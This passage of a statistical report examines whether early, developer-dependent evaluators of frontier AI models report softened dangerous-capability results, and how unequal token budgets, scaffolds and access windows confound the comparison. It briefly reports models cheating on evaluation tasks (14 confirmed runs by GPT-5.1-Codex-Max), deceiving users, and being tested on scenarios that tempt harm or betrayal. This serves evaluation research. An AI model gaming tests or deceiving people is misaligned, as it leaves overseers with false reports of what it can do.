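An analyst who wanted to report a lean could leave Mistral out and use the Wilcoxon test, while one who wanted to report no lean could keep Mistral or use the sign test. Both could defend their choices. Preventing this requires fixing the test and the rules for including pairs before anyone has seen the divergences. Since these eight divergences are already public, the 0.031 shouldn't carry much weight.

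The rule of one model per developer also matters. On its benchmarking methods page, Epoch AI notes that the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published GPQA Diamond score of 65%, while Epoch's own 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in how the two sides ran the test. If this model had represented Anthropic instead of Opus 4.1, the count would still have been 6 out of 8, but the average divergence would have risen from 0.66 to 1.7 points. The sign test is less sensitive than an average to one extreme pair, which is useful if that pair is a fluke but a drawback if it is the most important one on the list.

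None of this bears directly on testers who depend on developers for access, because seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves and the eighth from a third party. The pairs are also weak evidence about current models. Artificial Analysis reports a top GPQA Diamond score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves little room for two testers to disagree.

### Pooling the sizes

A p-value doesn't show how large a lean is. If the divergences are on a common scale and their standard errors are known, an analyst can estimate the average lean with a method called random-effects pooling. McKenzie and Brennan prefer pooling to counting signs wherever the data allow it. Each divergence d gets a weight

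w = 1 / (s² + τ²)

where s is its standard error and τ² is the variance of the true divergences from one pair to another. The estimated lean is the weighted average, Σwd / Σw, and its standard error is 1/√Σw. Precise pairs count for more than noisy ones. The τ² term allows for the possibility that early results really are more flattering for some models than for others, and it keeps one very precise pair from dominating.

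Given the standard errors in the table, the eight divergences vary less than we would expect from chance alone, so the estimate of τ² is zero. The pooled lean is +0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to +2.5. This interval is more informative than the sign test's p = 0.29. An average inflation of 5 points would be hard to reconcile with these data, but an inflation of 1 or 2 points is compatible with them. The data therefore support Epoch AI's reassuring conclusion only as far as large inflation is concerned.

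The divergences may vary so little because both scores come from the same questions. The standard errors apparently follow Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. A score is then uncertain partly because another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. But if the developer and the later tester used the same 198 questions, that uncertainty affects both scores equally and disappears from the difference, leaving only random variation in the model's answers and any differences in method.

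How much this matters depends on how many times each side ran the test. In one of Miller's illustrations, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. On that assumption, chance in the answers would give a standard error of about 2.9 points for a single run of 198 questions, and about 0.7 points for an average of 16 runs, the number Epoch AI uses for most models. If a developer ran the test once, the standard error of the divergence would be about 3 points, close to the figures in the table. If the developer also averaged 16 runs, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the divergences for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large would both be significant, in opposite directions.

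Standard errors can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical software understates them by 40% to 60%. An analyst who pooled such figures without correcting them would get a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. The sign test avoids this problem because it doesn't use standard errors.

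If both testers publish their results question by question, the analyst can calculate the standard error of a divergence directly. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each question and measuring how much those differences vary. He describes this for comparing two models, but the method works equally well for two tests of one model.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many early findings about dangerous abilities are yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold set by its developer. McNemar's test is the version of the sign test for paired verdicts. Suppose early and later testers both judge whether each of 40 models has crossed a threshold for hacking ability, with these invented results.

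| | Later verdict: not crossed | Later verdict: crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Early verdict: not crossed** | 24 | 9 |
| **Early verdict: crossed** | 2 | 5 |

The testers agreed on 29 models, so those provide no information about direction. On the other 11, the early verdict was more flattering 9 times and less flattering twice. A sign test on these 11 gives p = 0.065.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. An approximate form divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives (9 − 2)²/11 = 4.45 and p = 0.035. A compromise, the mid-p version, counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives p = 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions, judged the exact one too cautious and preferred the other two. In this example, the choice of version determines whether the result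 is significant, so it is also something to settle in advance.

An analyst should report the total number of models along with the p-value. Nine disagreements that favour the developer and two that go against it would give the same p-value among 4,000 models as among 40, but in the larger set early testers would almost always have been right.

### Why ten results on one model are not ten pairs

All these tests assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose an early tester has four days with a model and runs ten hacking tests on it with a poorly suited scaffold. A later tester repeats them with a better scaffold, and nine of the ten divergences are positive. If the analyst treats the ten pairs as independent, the sign test gives p = 0.021. But the poor scaffold explains most of the signs, so the ten pairs are closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

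Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be as informative as the related ones. For n results in groups of m, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between results in the same group. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the denominator as the factor by which a study has to grow when its subjects come in groups. If r is 0, the results are independent and the effective size is n. If r is 1, every result in a group is the same, and the effective size is simply the number of groups.

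Suppose an analyst has ten results on each of six models, and 42 of the 60 (70%) are positive. Treating the results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003. But if the correlation between results on the same model, r, is 0.5, the effective sample size is 60/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 11, and p rises to about 0.2. In educational studies r is mostly between 0 and 0.2, and even at 0.2 the effective sample size would be only about 21. Results on one AI model could easily be more correlated than that, because they share a checkpoint, a scaffold and a deadline.

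Ignoring this grouping is a common cause of p-values that are too small, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* warns about patients who attend the same medical practice. The same problem occurs within AI tests. In a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. The test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

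The simplest remedy is to count only one sign per model. The analyst has to fix the rule for choosing that result beforehand, because choosing afterwards could influence the answer. In McKenzie and Brennan's invented review, the reviewers take the most relevant outcome from each study, and if two are equally relevant they take the one with the better-validated measure. An analyst of AI tests could do the same, or use whichever sign most of a model's results have. Either way, the sample becomes much smaller. With six models, all six signs would have to be positive for the test to detect a lean.

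The alternative is a clustered analysis, which keeps all the results but treats each model as a unit. For example, one can draw whole models at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the share of positive divergences varies between draws. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with whole questions, because it tests several paraphrases of each and the answers are related. The method is reliable only with a fair number of groups, and six models would probably be too few.

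Pairs on different models can also be related if they share a tester. Epoch AI produced all eight of the later GPQA Diamond scores. It gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, even if the model chose the right option, and this rule pushed some older models below the 25% expected from random guessing. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%. If the rule lowered each of the eight models' scores by even half a point and the developers' scoring did not, all eight divergences would shift in the positive direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison would not reveal a systematic bias in its own method. Giving each model one sign does not correct for a consistent difference between testers.

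## Why does extra elicitation time push results one way without any softening?

Later testers usually have more time than early ones, and a count of signs cannot correct for this consistent difference. Extra time mostly raises scores rather than adding random noise, because a success is better evidence about a model's ability than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may be incapable of it or may have run out of tokens, used the wrong format for its commands, or needed a second attempt.

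Suppose a model could solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks under the best possible conditions. A tester with three days gets it to solve 25, and one with two months gets it to solve 35. Both underestimate the model, the first by more. The divergence is +10 points, although both testers worked honestly and reported everything they found. The developer often decides how long the early tester has, and a short deadline can produce a result that suits the developer.

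### What a larger token budget does

The most direct evidence comes from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026 with Irregular, a security company. Each tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the models a compaction tool, which condenses the record of earlier work so that a long attempt fits within the amount of text a model can take in at once.

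The success rate on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, b. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 points. On those figures, a later tester who only doubled the early tester's budget would record a divergence of about +5 points.

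AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Both caveats affect the size of b more than its direction.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, covers several other benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Performance on mathematical and academic questions improved by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

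A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. The model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. For example, no model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

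AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task it has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. If an early tester used the smaller budget and a later one used the larger, their estimates for the same model would differ by a factor of about seven.

Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, many of which stopped improving early. The lean from unequal effort is therefore probably stronger in pairs from 2026 than in those from 2024, and an estimate based on old models may be too low for new ones.

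#### Where more tokens help less

More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model in AISI's study stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) fits this pattern. Success on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, rose with the budget, but results on a test of defending against attacks did not meaningfully improve. Unequal budgets may therefore matter more for tests of hacking than for tests of other dangerous abilities.

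The logarithmic rule may also overestimate gains at high token counts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but the gain from each doubling of tokens peaked and then shrank. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks in November 2025, it saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt.

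More reasoning can lower a model's score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two fairly small open models did best on competition mathematics with about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse after that. But a tester with time to try several token budgets can keep the one that works best, so extra elicitation time need not lower the final result.

Testers can use a large token budget even in a short window. In a two-week evaluation, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget up to then. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average, and testers can run many at once. An early tester's small budget may therefore not be due to a lack of time. Time more directly limits human work, above all fitting the scaffold to an unfamiliar model.

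### What a better scaffold does

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

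OpenAI wanted a higher score, but the benchmark's own maintainers later found a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a newer model with both kinds of scaffold, at six levels of reasoning effort. One scaffold, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
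| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the model scored 34 points more at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest setting with the standard scaffold. The adapter also cost less at every setting. The gain here came from knowing how to set the model up, and even the highest reasoning setting in the standard scaffold did not make up for the lack of that knowledge.

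The low figures come from the standard scaffold, which ARC Prize uses deliberately to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It now reports both the low and high figures. But a tester who wants to know the most a model can do needs the higher one, and might not find the right settings to get it in a few days.

Later testers can also use what others have learned. Anyone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 could read OpenAI's advice about the two settings, which wasn't public when the early testers worked in June. Other companies build scaffolds too. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia.

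METR met the same problem in September 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview for less than a week before release. A few days of work on the scaffold improved the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR reported that the model did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but also that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. If METR had left out that caveat, a later tester who got higher scores with a better scaffold might have seemed to show that METR had softened its results.

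#### When extra work lowers a score

A new scaffold may also be worse. When METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimated 50% time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR could keep the better result, as can any tester with time to try both.

However, keeping the best result can inflate a score through luck. Suppose a later tester tries five equally good scaffolds, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Some of what a later tester gains from extra time may therefore be noise. METR avoids most of this problem by choosing a scaffold on practice tasks that are separate from the main test.

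Time spent on checking can lower a score. METR used a second model to look for cheating in 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The second model flagged 27 runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those as failures reduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also found seven broken or ambiguous tasks, and leaving those out would have raised the final estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

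Extra time spent on elicitation pushes results one way, but this is less clear for testing as a whole. A later tester who spends two extra months on better scaffolds will probably report a higher hacking score, but may report a lower one if they spend that time checking whether the model cheated.

### How long early testers get

The longest public list of access windows is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled it with help from Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The table shows some of its entries for outside testers.

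| Model | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
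| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

METR's report confirms the two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its page on GPT-4.5, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, confirms that access began a week before release. The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report, and they would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

Some testing windows have been longer. According to miclchen, outside experts tested versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in 2024. Many developers don't disclose how long testers had access, so the windows in the table may not be typical.

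METR says measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than several of these windows. The main test consists of about 1,000 runs, which should in theory take a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the software breaks or a task needs repair. Several people then review any runs that look like cheating. For a model that isn't public yet, METR first has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. A tester with three working days would have to skip much of this or prepare most of it in advance.

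In the passage miclchen quotes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, longer than any window in the table.

Testers can also have less usable time than the length of their access suggests. METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second would be treated as final. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. All the results in METR's report date from after the bug notice, except those that clearly concern an early checkpoint. The first eight days of access therefore contributed few of the results.

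### What this does to the sign test

Suppose extra effort raises later hacking scores by 5 points on average, and the divergences are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with no softening, the probability of a positive divergence is then Φ(5/10), or about 70%.

An ordinary sign test, which assumes that both directions are equally likely, will then give a significant result in about 42% of studies with 20 pairs and about 78% of those with 50. The lean in these studies is real, but softening did not cause it, so an analyst who took it as proof of softening would be wrong. Collecting more pairs makes this error more likely, and with 200 pairs it would be almost certain.

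The standard deviation may well be smaller than 10 points. TNW reports that OpenAI told Fortune most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same 5-point gain would make 84% of divergences positive, so more precise tests would make a harmless difference in effort look more suspicious.

A better test compares the count with the share of positives that effort alone would produce. If that share is q, the probability of k or more positives out of n is

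p = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

Setting q to one half gives the fair-coin test again, except that the p-value isn't doubled because the test is one-sided. A one-sided test makes sense here because the analyst wants to know whether there are more positives than effort can explain. With q = 0.7 and 20 pairs, 17 positives give p = 0.107 and 18 give p = 0.035, so a significant result at the 5% level requires at least 18 positives.

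The table gives the number of positives needed for other values of q. The first column shows the average gain from effort that would produce each share, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Average gain from effort | Positives expected without softening | Needed out of 20 | Needed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 15 | 32 |
| about 2.5 points | 60% | 17 | 37 |
| about 5 points | 70% | 18 | 41 |
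| about 8.5 points | 80% | 20 | 45 |

The stricter threshold makes softening harder to detect. If early testers do soften, and this adds another 5 points to the average divergence, about 84% of divergences would be positive. A study with 20 pairs would then reach 18 positives only about 36% of the time, and one with 50 pairs would reach 41 about 74% of the time.

If the gap in effort is large enough, counting positive divergences can't detect softening. On AISI's example figures, a later tester with ten times the token budget would gain about 18 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, effort alone would make about 96% of divergences positive. All 20 of 20 pairs would then be positive nearly half the time, so no count from 20 pairs could be evidence of softening.

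#### Choosing the benchmark

These results depend on q, which nobody has measured for AI tests in general. An analyst who assumed q was 60% when it was really 70% would require only 17 positives out of 20 and raise a false alarm in about 11% of studies, instead of the intended 5% or less. An analyst who assumed 80% would require all 20 and miss the softening in the example above about 97% of the time. It seems sensible to report the result for several values of q and let readers judge which is realistic. For example, 19 positives out of 20 would be significant if q were 60% or 70%, but not if it were 80%.

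Curves of success against token budget could help set q, because they show roughly how much of a divergence a known difference in budget would explain. No such curve exists for the skill of the people who adapt the scaffold.

The correction can also go too far. If the analyst sets q from the effort that both sides actually made, the benchmark will make the same allowance for a tester who stopped at a reassuring score as for one who ran out of time. The corrected test is therefore better at detecting softening in the analysis or the choice of tests than softening through reduced effort, which requires a different design to detect.

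### Where the effect weakens or reverses

On ordinary benchmarks, unequal effort makes early results less flattering. If an early tester had run GPT-6 Astra with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and a later one had used the Provider Adapter, the divergence would have been −37.2 points. Combining hacking and benchmark results can therefore hide the effect. If effort alone makes 70% of hacking divergences positive and 70% of benchmark divergences negative, ten pairs of each will yield about ten positives out of 20, so the analyst will see no lean.

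This assumes early testers made less effort than later ones. But developers have plenty of time with their own models and good reason to use the best set-up for a launch-day benchmark. TNW points out that widespread reports compared Astra's 99.9% using the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% using the standard scaffold. If a later tester used only the standard scaffold, Astra's divergence would be +37.2 points. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so nobody concealed anything.

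Some developers also try hard to get high scores on dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, including "helpful-only" ones, and many of its published results on dangerous abilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest. A later tester with only the released model would tend to get a lower score, making the divergence negative. An analyst should therefore expect q to differ between developers' own results and those of outside testers with a few days' access.

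#### Misbehaviour

Average rates of misbehaviour don't necessarily rise with more testing. If a model deceives users in 4% of conversations, a tester who runs ten times as many will get a more precise figure, but it will still be about 4%. The rate may depend more on how the test is written. METR (2026) noted in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Different wording could move the result either way, so for average rates it may be reasonable to start by assuming that both directions are equally likely.

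Extra testing time pushes results one way when the tester reports whether a behaviour ever occurred. Suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 200. A tester who runs 50 conversations has about a 22% chance of seeing it, and one who runs 1,000 has more than a 99% chance. The tester would probably report no cases early on, and almost certainly report at least one later.

METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that tempt it to harm people or betray its employer, and the model never took the harmful action. But a model that took the harmful action 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of never doing so in 30 independent runs.

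#### What early testers have that later ones lack

Early testers may get less time but better access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR could not independently verify this, but such help could save a tester days of trial and error.

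For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models, including an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain that a chain of thought can help a tester tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing or underperforming.

Early testers may also have model versions and information that never become public. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, testers of earlier Anthropic models worked with unfinished safeguards and data on the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A tester with only the public model faces the finished safeguards, and request limits for ordinary customers can make it hard to run enough attempts.

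So testers may learn less about a model's hacking ability from two months with a public account than from one week with an unrestricted version. For pairs like this, q could be well below 70%, or even below 50%.

#### Academic testers

Later testers don't always make more effort, either. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how academic papers test language models. From 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 that evaluate these models. For 12,668 of them, they used Epoch AI's index of overall capability to compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time.

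The median paper tested models 10.45 index points below the best available. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. But most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so most of the audit's test dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers do seem to test models weaker than the best available, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

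A weak set-up biases a matched pair, but using an old model doesn't. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical but typical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini with a single plain prompt, no tools and no reasoning mode. If an academic group tested a model's hacking ability that way, a professional evaluator with a week of early access would probably have got a higher score, and the divergence would be negative.

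Readers often can't tell which kind of test they are looking at. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The audit is a good reason not to treat a later date as a measure of effort, though it doesn't show why researchers chose their models or whether better set-ups would have changed their findings. To set q, an analyst has to check the budget, scaffold and access behind each result, and leave out pairs for which the later tester didn't report those details.

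## How can softening be told apart from unequal effort?

The corrected sign test depends on an estimate of how often effort alone makes a divergence positive, and nobody has a good one. An analyst can avoid needing that estimate by comparing results in a way that holds effort equal, measures its effect or leaves it out. Some of the designs below come from medicine, where researchers have similar problems. The examples about testers use invented figures unless they cite a source.

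### Repeating the early test with equal effort

The most direct method is for an unaffiliated tester to repeat the early test after release under the same limits, for example eight days and 10 million tokens per attempt. Differences in effort should then no longer push the results apart in one direction, so a 50% chance of either direction is again a reasonable benchmark for the sign test.

The later tester can also run the test a second time without those limits. On a test of a dangerous ability, this splits the divergence into two parts:

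divergence = (unlimited result − limited result) + (limited result − early result)

Suppose the early tester reported 20%, and the later one gets 23% under the same limits and 35% without them. Effort accounts for 12 points of the 15-point gap. Softening, different versions of the model and chance together account for the other 3.

The main advantage of equal effort is that the analyst doesn't have to guess how much effort affects the divergences. It improves statistical power only modestly. If softening adds 5 points to divergences with a standard deviation of 10, a one-sided sign test on 50 equal-effort pairs will detect it about 83% of the time. The corrected test, also one-sided, detected it about 74% of the time when unequal effort added another 5 points.

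The design assumes that equal days and tokens mean equal effort, which is doubtful. A later tester may have read months of advice about the model, such as OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3, which would help them get more done in eight days. But the early tester may have had the developer's help or an unrestricted version.

The comparison also depends on which limits the later tester copies. Suppose the early tester had ten days but stopped after four, with a reassuring score of 20%. A later tester who also stops after four days will get about 20% and find nothing wrong, while one who uses all ten might get 28%. The later tester should therefore match the time the early tester was allowed, which is possible only if early testers disclose it. Repeating the same tests has a similar drawback, because any bias in the early tester's choice of tests will carry over.

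### Estimating the divergence at equal effort

If nobody has repeated the early tests under equal limits, an analyst may still be able to estimate what would have happened. This takes a collection of pairs in which the difference in effort varies, and a regression of this form:

divergence = a + b × log₂(later effort / early effort) + chance

Each doubling of the later tester's relative effort adds b points to the expected divergence. The intercept a is the expected divergence when both testers make the same effort, because the logarithm of relative effort is then zero. If differences between versions average out, the analyst can read a as softening.

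For example, suppose the later testers in four pairs used 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the early token budget, and the divergences were +3, +8, +14 and +19 points. The best-fitting line has a slope of 5.4 points per doubling and an intercept of 2.9, so softening would account for about 3 points in each pair.

This works only if some pairs are close to equal effort. If access-dependent testers always have short windows and unaffiliated testers always take months, dependence and lack of time go together in every pair. The analyst then has to extend the line well beyond the data, which makes the intercept very imprecise. With 20 pairs spread evenly on the logarithmic scale from equal effort to 16 times the effort, and a scatter of 10 points around the line, the standard error of the intercept is about 4 points. It rises to about 15 points if all 20 pairs lie between 8 and 32 times the effort.

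The line may also curve. *When Agents Slow Down* found that the gain from each doubling of tokens eventually shrinks. Suppose nobody softens anything, and later testers with 8, 16 and 32 times the effort gain 15, 18 and 20 points. A straight line fitted to those three values has an intercept of almost +8 points, which an analyst would mistake for softening.

More pairs of the same kind would make the intercept more precise, but they wouldn't remove the error from fitting a straight line to a relationship that may be curved. Results from an access-dependent tester with a long window, or from an unaffiliated tester who deliberately stops after a few days, would help. The second should be easy to arrange.

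The analyst also has to decide what counts as effort. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a scientific AI service, and had other models judge the results. Across all 1,602 runs, those with more turns tended to score higher. But within seven of the nine models, longer runs tended to score lower, because a long run usually meant the model was stuck. Testers may likewise spend an extra week on a model because the software keeps breaking. It therefore seems better to measure effort by the days and tokens testers were allowed than by the amounts they used. This also keeps the regression from adjusting away the effect of a tester stopping early on purpose.

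### Comparing measures that flatter in opposite directions

More effort raises scores on most tests of ability, but high scores favour the developer on only some of them. An analyst can use this difference to separate effort from softening without knowing how many days or tokens anyone used.

Let S be the number of points that softening adds to a divergence, and E the number of points that the later tester gains from extra effort. On a hacking test, softening lowers the early score and effort raises the later one, so both add to the divergence. On an ordinary benchmark, softening raises the early score and still adds S, but effort raises the later score and takes away E. So

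- dangerous abilities: D₁ = S + E
- ordinary benchmarks: D₂ = S − E

Adding the two equations gives S = (D₁ + D₂)/2, and subtracting them gives E = (D₁ − D₂)/2. If the average divergence is +8 points on hacking tests and −2 points on benchmarks, then S = (8 − 2)/2 = 3 and E = (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

The weak point is the assumption that S and E are the same on both kinds of test. If the gain from effort is E₁ on hacking tests and E₂ on benchmarks, half the sum of the divergences is really

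(D₁ + D₂)/2 = average softening + (E₁ − E₂)/2

The same +8 and −2 can then have very different explanations.

| Assumption | Softening, hacking | Softening, benchmarks | Effort, hacking | Effort, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening and effort are the same on both | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Testers soften only hacking results | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody softens | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The explanation without softening is plausible. AISI found that larger token budgets raised success on hacking tasks but not on HealthBench's medical questions, and extra effort can't raise scores much on a benchmark where models already score 96%. On ARC-AGI-3, however, a better scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 to 80 points at the settings that used reasoning. If the benchmarks in the comparison were like ARC-AGI-3, half the sum would underestimate softening and might be negative.

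Another plausible assumption is that testers soften only their hacking results. An outside evaluator who studies dangerous abilities has little reason to inflate a mathematics score, particularly when the developer publishes its own. Under this assumption, the estimate of softening is 6 points instead of 3. Both estimates are zero only when the two divergences cancel out.

#### Negative-control outcomes

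A benchmark that nobody has a reason to soften is much like what epidemiologists call a negative-control outcome. This is an outcome that the supposed cause does not affect but that is open to the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularising the term. *Causal inference with observational data* gives the example of smoking, which is associated with suicide and could plausibly contribute to it. But smoking is equally strongly associated with homicide, which it does not plausibly cause, so the link with suicide may well have another explanation too.

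With AI tests, the supposed cause is the early tester's dependence on the developer, the outcome is the hacking score and the control is the benchmark score. In the example above, the later tester's scores were 8 points higher on hacking and 2 points higher on the benchmark. If softening can't have affected the benchmark, the 2 points must come from effort or some other difference between the tests. Subtracting them leaves 6 points of softening.

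*Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) sets out two assumptions behind this kind of subtraction. The same hidden factors must affect both outcomes, and they must shift both by the same number of points. In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) call the assumption of equal bias "restrictive and probably unrealistic", especially when the outcomes are on different scales. It is therefore risky to subtract a gain on a benchmark scored in percent from a difference in time horizons measured in hours.

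Penning de Vries and Groenwold also warn that a control may show no difference because two biases cancel out. Suppose extra effort raises the later benchmark score by 5 points, but the later tester gives no credit for badly formatted answers, which lowers the score by 5. The analyst would see no change on the benchmark and wrongly conclude that effort did not affect the hacking score.

A good control should respond to effort much as the test of interest does. A programming benchmark is probably a better control for hacking than a set of medical questions, because larger token budgets help with both programming and hacking. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to state beforehand which bias they expect, in which direction, and what they will count as no effect.

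Schuemie and colleagues used 37 negative controls in one example and 67 in another to estimate how far results stray when there is no real effect. An analyst could do the same for AI tests with ordinary benchmarks. Suppose scores on 40 benchmarks rise by an average of 4 points between early and later tests, with a standard deviation of 3. A hacking score that rose by 8 points would be 1.3 standard deviations above that average, which is unremarkable (p = 0.18). A rise of 12 points would be much harder to explain by effort (p = 0.008). This method allows the gain from effort to vary between tests, but it still assumes that hacking is not unusually sensitive to effort.

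### Having both testers measure again after release

An early result from a tester who relies on the developer for access and a later result from an unaffiliated tester differ in both who ran the test and when. To separate these effects, both testers can test the released model with equal time and the same token budget. The results on a hacking test might look like this.

| | Before release | After release |
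|---|---|---|
| Access-dependent tester | 20% | 31% |
| Unaffiliated tester | no access | 35% |

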